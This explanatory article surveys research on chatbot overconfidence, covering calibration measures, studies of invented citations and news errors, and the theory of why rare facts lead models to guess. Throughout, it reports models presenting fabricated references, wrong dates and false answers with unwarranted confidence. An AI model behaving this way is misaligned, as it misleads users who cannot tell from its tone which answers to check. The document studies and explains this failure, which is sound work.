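# Overconfidence of AI models on citations, specific facts and recent events

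## What it means for a chatbot to be overconfident

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns the patterns of written language from enormous amounts of text. A chatbot is overconfident when its average confidence in its answers is higher than the share of them that are right.

How overconfident a chatbot is depends a great deal on the question. If a user asks which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis, it will answer "carbon dioxide", correctly and without hedging. If the user asks for three references on hearing loss among church organists, it may list three with authors, journals and years, even though one or more of the papers do not exist. The two replies sound equally confident, so the user can't tell from the wording which one to check.

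*Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations* (Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler, 2023), a letter to a medical journal, describes an early case of fabrication in print, a ChatGPT summary of three studies. The summary was believable, if thin on detail, but ChatGPT had made all of it up. The program had no internet access at the time and its training text stopped in September 2021, so it could not have read anything from 2023.

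### Answering from memory and answering from search

A language model writes by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one and adds it to the text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers train it on a vast body of text. Post-training, which includes learning from human ratings, then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

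A model has no separate step for looking up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The natural continuation is a date, and a freshly pretrained model will produce one even if Kalai's birthday appeared nowhere in its training text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, also distinguishes predicting plausible continuations from retrieving verified facts.

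An answer of this kind comes from memory, meaning the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Many chatbots can also search. The program sends out a query and gives the retrieved text to the model, which uses it to predict an answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats memory and search separately, which is useful because they fail differently. When a model answers from memory, errors usually occur because it never learned the fact or learned it too weakly. When it searches, the program may not find the page containing the fact, or the model may misread it.

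Chatbots that can search the web don't always do so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They got three different titles, all wrong, and none of the systems had searched the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) raises the same problem for breaking news. An error rate therefore means little unless one knows whether the chatbot searched.

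A model's memory also ends at its training cutoff, the date when its training text stops. Developers usually publish this date, though the date when a model's knowledge measurably ends can be different. Without search, the model has no information about later events. It can still write about them, because it can predict an answer to a question about last week as smoothly as one about the French Revolution.

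### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Authors differ over how much the confident presentation matters. Suppose a treaty dates from 1912, and one model writes "The parties signed in 1911" while another writes "I think it was 1911, but check this." Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so they count only the first answer. They treat a properly hedged mistake as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. OpenAI also begins with confident falsehoods, but when it turns to test scores it equates the hallucination rate with the plain error rate, which doesn't separate hedged errors from confident ones.

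The word also covers cases where a model contradicts its prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got "2" or "3" every time. Mistakes about citations, dates and news mostly concern facts that are not in the prompt.

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know", which complicates every score. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on the other 40, its accuracy is 40% on all the questions and 67% on the 60 it attempted. Its error rate can correctly be reported as 20% of the questions or a third of the attempts. Yona and colleagues want researchers to track both forms of accuracy, because a model that abstains on every question makes no errors but is useless.

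### Calibration and overconfidence in numbers

Suppose now that a model attaches to each answer a probability that the answer is right. The model is calibrated if those probabilities match what happens: of all its answers at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow their measure of miscalibration from psychology:

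overconfidence = average confidence − average accuracy

Average confidence is the mean probability that the model gave for the answers it chose, and average accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. Average confidence minus average accuracy is positive if the model is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. This measure applies only to a set of questions. One wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show overconfidence, because a calibrated model should get one in ten of those wrong.

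The other common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy inside each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all the bins. Ten bins of equal width are usual, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

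A small invented case shows why one needs both numbers.

| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6 | 60% | +30 points |
| 10 | 70% | 9 | 90% | −20 points |
| All 20 | 80% on average | 15 | 75% | +5 points |

Over all twenty answers the model is overconfident by 5 points, but the ECE is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.25, or 25 points. The pooled figure is small only because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. If the top row held obscure questions and the row below it easy ones, the average would hide the overconfidence on obscure questions, which matters to someone about to rely on one of those answers. ECE has the opposite weakness, because it measures the size of the gaps but not their direction.

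Neither measure directly shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination; Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The twenty answers in the table score 0.30, worse than chance, because most of the wrong ones are in the high-confidence row.

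### Three things that go by the name of confidence

All these formulas need a number for confidence, and researchers get it from different places.

Token probability comes from inside the model, and an ordinary user never sees it. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability the model gives each letter from A to D. For an answer in words, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low just for being long. This measures how expected the wording was, which is related to whether the answer is true but is not the same thing.

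Whether a model looks overconfident also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models and measured their token probabilities in different contexts, without changing the answers or the verdicts on whether they were right. The average score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

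Stated confidence is the probability that a model gives, when asked, of its answer being right. Kim and Kang ask the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Other researchers let the model choose from a scale of phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer seven, from "very low" to "very high", and convert them into equal steps from 0 to 1. A stated figure such as "90%" is text that the model predicts in the same way as the answer, not a measurement.

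A chatbot also expresses confidence through its tone, such as whether it says "it was", "it was probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Most people go by tone because they see it without having to ask. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges consistently reflect the model's own confidence. They asked a model each question many times, counted how often the other replies contradicted a given sentence, and averaged the results for each hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and varied from one kind of task to another, so a chatbot's "perhaps" carries some information, but not much.

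These quantities can differ for the same answer, and not always in the same direction. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence far above token probability. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models and found that token probability tended to be higher. They distrust this comparison, though, because their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

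Overconfidence can also be measured by tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an "overconfidence rate", the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. This rate is useful, but it is not the same as confidence minus accuracy. It cannot be negative, and because it involves no probability, it cannot show whether the strong wording meant 85% or 100% confidence.

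### What citation and news studies measure

Most studies of invented citations and of chatbots' handling of news measure only error, not confidence. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten models generate references in four academic fields and searched for each reference in three scholarly databases. The study gives each reference a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year match a database record, and counts it as confirmed at 80 or above. This score does not measure the model's confidence. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) notes that earlier audits often classified references only as real or fabricated, and adds a third category for those that can't be resolved. This measures error more finely but still doesn't measure confidence.

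News studies rely on tone to judge overconfidence. For Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content*, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center tested ChatGPT on two hundred quotations from publishers. They counted it as acknowledging a difficulty when it used a word such as "might" or "appears", or said it could not find the article. The magazine's follow-up, *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, likewise refers to tone when it describes "confidently incorrect answers".

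An unhedged false answer looks confident to the reader, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself was confident. This is especially true of citations, because a reference consists of names, a title and a year, and by convention does not include words like "probably". A model that gave a false reference might have put its confidence at 40% if asked. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) did record the models' stated confidence in each reply. The study asked models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter, and let them answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

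Measuring overconfidence requires a model's stated confidence as well as its error rate. Suppose a model gets 40% of its references and 40% of its obscure dates wrong. If its stated confidence is 60% for the references and 95% for the dates, it is calibrated on the references and overconfident by 35 points on the dates. A higher error rate for citations than for science questions shows that citations are harder for the model, but does not by itself show that the model is more overconfident about them.

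Confidence studies can also miss unprompted expressions of doubt in a model's replies. Michael and colleagues discarded a small number of replies (54) containing "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

### The kinds of question

The baseline is general knowledge, meaning widely known facts that recur throughout the training text, such as the capitals of countries. Michael and colleagues test general knowledge with SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia. Chatbots have a worse reputation on requests for citations, specific facts and recent events.

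- Citations: the model has to name a work that exists, get its details right, and choose one that supports the point. A database check such as Naser's covers existence and leaves the last requirement untested.
- Specific facts: names, dates and figures that few texts mention. Many are arbitrary, like a stranger's birthday, in that no amount of reasoning from other facts will yield them.
- Recent events: anything close to the training cutoff or after it.

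Citations, specific facts and recent events overlap. A citation is made up of specific facts, and a request for this year's papers on a narrow subject involves all three. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) comes close to comparing them directly. It uses 784 questions, of which 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about matters after the model's cutoff. For each question, it records the token probability and whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused. The groups are comparable because one model answers all the questions under one scoring rule. However, the paper doesn't test citations, and it measures only the model's internal confidence.

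Comparisons across separate studies are less precise. A SciQ question includes the right answer among four options, while a request for references offers no options, and the two also differ in how familiar the material is. Difficulty matters too, since stated confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. A difference in overconfidence between a science quiz and a citation audit can therefore reflect format, familiarity or difficulty, as well as anything specific to citations.

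## General knowledge compared with harder questions

Michael and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of how confidence varies with the kind of question. They gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with every answer. The models' average confidence was 88% and they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. This overall figure depends on the mix of questions, because results vary a great deal between sets. The table shows five of the sets, and each figure is a simple average of the paper's per-model results.

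| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| HaluEval | Rating a ready-made answer | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

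Whether models were overconfident or underconfident on general knowledge varied by benchmark. Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on SciQ, a set of science questions that they nearly always get right. Ten were overconfident on BoolQ, a set of trivia questions that they get wrong about one time in five.

Four of the eleven models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at least 95% of the 86 logic puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Those seven were all overconfident, by 26 to 55 points, while GPT-o3 was underconfident by 15 points.

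In HaluEval, the models judged ready-made answers instead of answering questions themselves. The prompt showed a short passage and an answer, presented as the model's own, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Nearly half of these answers were false by design, so "accuracy" was 52% for every model. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%, which is about right, but Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%. The 17 points in the table reflect a failure to spot false answers, not difficulty recalling facts.

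### Underconfidence on easy questions

On SciQ, GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time, but its average confidence was only 83%. On the reading passages, Claude Haiku 3 was right 88% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%. In the Psychonomic Society podcast interview *The overconfidence of LLMs*, however, Trent Cash, a psychologist who studies chatbots' confidence, guessed that models asked for a country's capital would be right every time and well calibrated.

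Part of the underconfidence on very easy questions is due to arithmetic. A model that gets 98% of its answers right can be overconfident by 2 points at most, but it can be underconfident by much more. This doesn't explain a gap of 15 or 20 points, however. With a gap that large, a program that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer would send many correct ones.

These results are about stated confidence, not tone, so they don't show that chatbots fill easy answers with "perhaps" and "probably".

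### LifeEval

A science quiz and a logic test differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a man who has reached 25, a model might guess 78 and put the chance of being within five years at 35%.

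US government life tables supply the true probability. Write q_i for the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that a person aged a survives to age i is

S_i = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_(a+1)) × … × (1 − q_(i−1))

and the chance that a guess of k years is within r years of the truth is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r.

The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so their guesses were nearly as good as the tables allow. Their confidence was much less accurate. When a guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident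 by about 12 on the easiest, although the subject never changed and every question stated the margin allowed.

Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other six were ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that confidence stays the same however hard the questions are, so every point of lost accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly moved from its average of 80%.

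The reasoning models may have done better partly because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. An AI judge found clear use of the tables' exact values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from GPT-o3, and none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of the tables, the gap remained, with average slopes of 0.20 and 0.73. But this left at most 45 answers from each of the three models that had used the tables most, and GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41.

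### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment with three levels of difficulty. At the first level, 87% of participants succeeded, more than their own estimates implied. At the two harder levels, they overestimated their chances, even after an early success.

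The effect can arise from noise alone, without any bias. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right. Suppose also that the model's only guide to difficulty is a cue that is correct three times out of four.

Three quarters of the questions that the cue marks as easy really are easy, so the model correctly answers 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 = 80% of them. It correctly answers 50% of those marked as hard. If the model states these figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated.

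Now a researcher sorts the questions by their real difficulty. On the easy half, the model's average confidence is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5%, and its accuracy is 95%. On the hard half, its average confidence is 57.5% and its accuracy is 35%. The model is underconfident by 22.5 points on the easy half and overconfident by 22.5 points on the hard half, although it has no overall bias. A researcher who tested it only on hard questions, such as obscure dates, would find it considerably overconfident.

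Michael and colleagues also use noise to explain their result: confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does. In LifeEval, a straight line through the hardest and easiest results shows confidence falling by only 5.6 points for every 10-point fall in the true probability. How models are asked for their confidence also seems to matter. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested asking for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. This reduced overconfidence and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty, closer to the human pattern.

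Noise doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. In the invented example the two errors cancel out, but the real models were overconfident by 9 points overall. Michael and colleagues attribute part of this to the number of hard questions in their test, and part to "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks without any sign that they are missing.

### Whether some subjects are more than just hard

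Michael and colleagues' figures suggest that overconfidence depends on the task as well as its difficulty, so the hard-easy effect may not fully explain overconfidence on subjects where accuracy is low, such as citations and recent events. The seven models that struggled with the logic puzzles got 37% right on average and gave 78% confidence. At the same accuracy, the line through the LifeEval results shows confidence of about 50%, which is 28 points lower. This comparison is rough, since the LifeEval line averages all eleven models.

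More direct evidence comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Two of its four question categories are hard in different ways. "Word lookup" questions ask for an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a *Harry Potter* novel. "Unknowable" questions ask about things that only someone on the spot could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question correctly answered 56% of the word-lookup questions and 28% of the unknowable ones.

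On the unknowable questions, the better models gave a confidence of about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst-calibrated model in the study, was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident on word lookup. Low accuracy doesn't seem to lead to overconfidence when the wording makes it clear that the model can't know the answer. A request for references looks more like word lookup, since the works exist and nothing in the request shows which details the model never learned.

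That parallel has limits, partly because each category has only 50 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so overconfidence on word lookup is not universal. Many models also refused word-lookup questions, mostly because of copyright concerns, and the study scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University comparison of chatbots with people, shows a similar divide. Its first tests covered events that had not yet happened. ChatGPT predicted that it would pick 67.1% of American football winners correctly, and it picked 66.4%. Google's Bard predicted 65.7% and achieved 56.7%, a difference just short of statistical significance. For nine Academy Awards, Gemini, Bard's successor, predicted an average of 6.13 correct picks and got exactly that. ChatGPT predicted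 5.83 and got 5.20, a difference that could be due to chance.

Cash and colleagues then ran two quizzes on specific facts. The first asked, for example, whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The second asked about a university's private data, such as whether its women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% right on average. The table compares the share of questions each group got right with the share it estimated afterwards.

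| | Popular culture: right | Popular culture: estimate | University: right | University: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 44% | 52% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 54% | 76% |
| Gemini Flash | 45% | 75% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet | 73% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% | 62% | 47% | 58% |

ChatGPT and Gemini were far more overconfident here than on football and films, though the tests used different versions of the chatbots and the forecasting samples were small. Claude Sonnet was underconfident on the first quiz and only slightly overconfident on the second, so overconfidence varies by model as well as by question.

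The people in the study also tended to adjust their estimates after a task, but Gemini adjusted its estimates badly. In a drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

Good calibration on upcoming football games doesn't carry over to games played since the model's training cutoff. A question about an upcoming game makes it clear that the result is uncertain, and Cash and colleagues also supplied the teams' records. But a question about a game played since the cutoff looks just like a question about any other past game.

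*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared types of factual question across nine models and three question sets, and found persistent miscalibration, particularly on questions about people. This may bear on citations, because a reference includes its authors' names. But Chhikara measured expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the result doesn't by itself show that the models were overconfident about people. Chhikara also found that some large models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated on easier questions.

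In the same study, letting the models choose between the right answer and plausible wrong ones raised accuracy by as much as 460% and cut ECE by as much as 90%. Multiple-choice results such as SciQ's may therefore make models look better than they would on open questions.

There is also evidence against treating factual recall as a special weakness. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort and ability from 1 to 10. The hard tasks included AA-Omniscience, a test of specialised factual knowledge. The ratings predicted failure better on recall tasks than on tasks needing several steps of reasoning. However, ratings can help separate right answers from wrong ones and still be too high overall, and almost every model was overconfident. On standard tasks this overconfidence shrank as models got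 larger, but on hard tasks it remained substantial even in large models.

Working through an answer may improve a model's calibration less on facts than on mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence before and after answering and found that calibration improved most on mathematics and only a little on factual recall, presumably because the working shows signs of a failed calculation but not of a misremembered date. However, in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly worse calibrated after answering trivia questions and much worse after logic problems.

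### Newer models and the missing comparison

Most of the models in Michael and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and later work finds that high confidence in wrong answers has persisted. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by models from six companies, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 had a confidence below 50. The audit also found that the models were right far less often than their usual 90–100% confidence implied. The 72% figure alone wouldn't establish overconfidence, since a calibrated model that was nearly always right would also make most of its few mistakes at high confidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90–100%, while Fable 5's figures varied more.

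*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also reports that models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When a model replied that it didn't know, its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the score added little information.

This work largely omits recent events. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which includes Anthropic's Sonnet 5, excludes claims whose truth changes over time. Its short-answer test also has only 99 questions per model.

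No study appears to measure stated confidence on general knowledge, citations, specific facts and recent events with the same method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* comes closest, but it does not cover citations or measure stated confidence. The comparison therefore relies on quizzes and reasoning tests, which show that stated confidence falls too little as questions get harder, and on audits of citations and news answers, which mostly measure error alone. To find out whether models are more overconfident about citations than the difficulty would predict, researchers would have to compare the same models' stated confidence in references and in other answers they get right equally often.

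## Why rare facts lead a model to guess

Some chatbot errors on obscure facts have a statistical cause that would affect any program that learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a pretrained model that predicts text well must write false statements of certain kinds, even if everything in its training text is true. OpenAI's 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

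### Arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule leads to that conclusion, so a model that never read about the lunch can't work it out.

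The same example shows that a model can predict text well and still produce false statements. "Sandwich" is a sensible suggestion after "tuna" on a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, however natural they sound.

The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which each training document contains at most one fact, every statement in the documents is true, and plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The boldest assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, is that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Real training text contains errors, which models copy, so according to the preprint, real error rates are likely to be higher than the minimum it proves.

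### From writing statements to judging them

The preprint starts with an easier task than writing, which is to mark statements as valid or invalid. It divides all the plausible statements on a subject into V, the set of true ones, and E, the set of false ones. Half of the test items come from V, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are picked at random from E.

Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability of writing a statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, the statement counts as valid; otherwise it counts as invalid. The classification error is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The generation error is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The theorem connects them:

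generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's writing above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of 2 follows from the two kinds of mistake that the rule can make:

- It can mark a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the rule marks it valid only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice as much. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
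- It can mark a true statement invalid. Such statements make up some share of the training text and half that share of the test. The model writes statements from below the threshold about as often as the training text contains them, give or take δ. Very little of that writing can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| there. The rest is false.

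If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model that has to name the date has nothing to go on, so it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Of these dates, 364 are wrong. Each date's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule marks every date invalid. This misclassifies only the real date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the classification error is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives a generation error of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

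### Counting the facts that appear once

The error rate for birthdays in general depends on how many questions will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. Nobody can count these questions directly, but researchers can estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item from a source is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

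If you remove one statement at random from the training text, it will be new compared with the rest only if it appeared once. The share of statements that appear only once is therefore the chance that the removed statement is new, and the next statement from the same source should be new about as often.

This share is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. For birthdays, it is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the N training examples, divided by N.

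The preprint then shows that a model can only guess about unseen people. Training never used their birthdays, so the finished model doesn't depend on them, and the proof can treat them as if chance picked them after training had ended. Whichever dates the rule marks valid, its expected error on these people is one half. Twice the classification error is therefore at least about as large as the share of unseen cases, which the singleton rate estimates. With its correction terms, the result is:

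generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as N grows.

The preprint also proves that the bound can't be much higher. It describes a calibrated model whose error rate is, with the same probability, at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N.

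### An example with 1,000 birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. If users then ask 1,000 birthday questions about the same mix of people, about 200 should concern people whose birthday the model never saw. A model that has memorized everything it read gets the other 800 right. It has to guess on the 200, and since one guess in 365 is right, it gets about 199 wrong.

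The model makes these errors about people who never appeared in its training data. The 200 people who appeared once help estimate how much is missing from that data, but the model may have memorized their birthdays perfectly.

The singleton rate is also a fraction of statements rather than of people. If the text covered 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements and the singleton rate would be less than 5%.

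The example is only an illustration, because the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. With N = 1,000, the third term is (35 + 41.4) / 31.6, or 2.4, which puts the lower bound on the error rate far below zero. With the same singleton rate and a δ of zero, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million statements and at least 18.0% for a hundred million.

Even a training text as large as the web contains many singletons, or facts that appear exactly once, and Kalai and Vempala give two reasons for this. First, developers remove duplicate documents before training. Second, in many natural collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows, because new text adds new facts as well as repeating old ones. The minutes of a public meeting, for example, may contain dozens of details found on no other page.

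### Spelling and capital cities

A model that invents a birthday will usually spell every word in the sentence correctly. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can easily distinguish "greetings" from "greatings". The classification error is close to zero, and so is the bound on the generation error. OpenAI's summary of the research compares this with labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label each photograph "cat" or "dog", but not with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture is related to the date.

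Nothing about Australia implies that its capital is Canberra, so the fact is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday. But the training text repeats it many times, so a model can learn it without a rule. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get capitals wrong, and they make the same point about Einstein's birthday in the preprint.

Rarity doesn't explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one D. The preprint attributes such errors to a poor model rather than to missing knowledge.

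### What calibration means in the theorem

The bound matters only if δ is small, that is, if the model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. Their definition concerns how often a model writes things, not how confident it is in its answers. A model is calibrated if, for any given probability, the statements it writes with that probability are, on average, equally common in real text.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If it has no information about a person's birthday, giving each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. But when it generates a sentence stating the birthday, it has to pick one date, as in "She was born on 7 March". That sentence is almost certainly false, and it doesn't show the reader that the model gave the date a probability of only 1/365.

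Pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration. It adjusts the model to give high probability to text that people wrote. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities up by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training should make such a simple improvement. The preprint shows that δ is exactly the slope of the training loss under this rescaling, so δ should be near zero once rescaling no longer helps. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match worse.

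The theorem sets a minimum for errors, but it doesn't prove that the model is overconfident. A pretrained model may make those errors while giving each invented date a tiny token probability. If a chatbot then states 90% confidence in such a date, the high figure must have some other cause.

### Abstention and other ways around the bound

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The bound applies to pretrained models that reproduce the patterns of their training text, and a model can avoid it by declining to answer. They describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do.

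Chatbots don't always abstain when they don't know an answer. In a test described in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Common tests give no credit for abstaining, which encourages models to guess.

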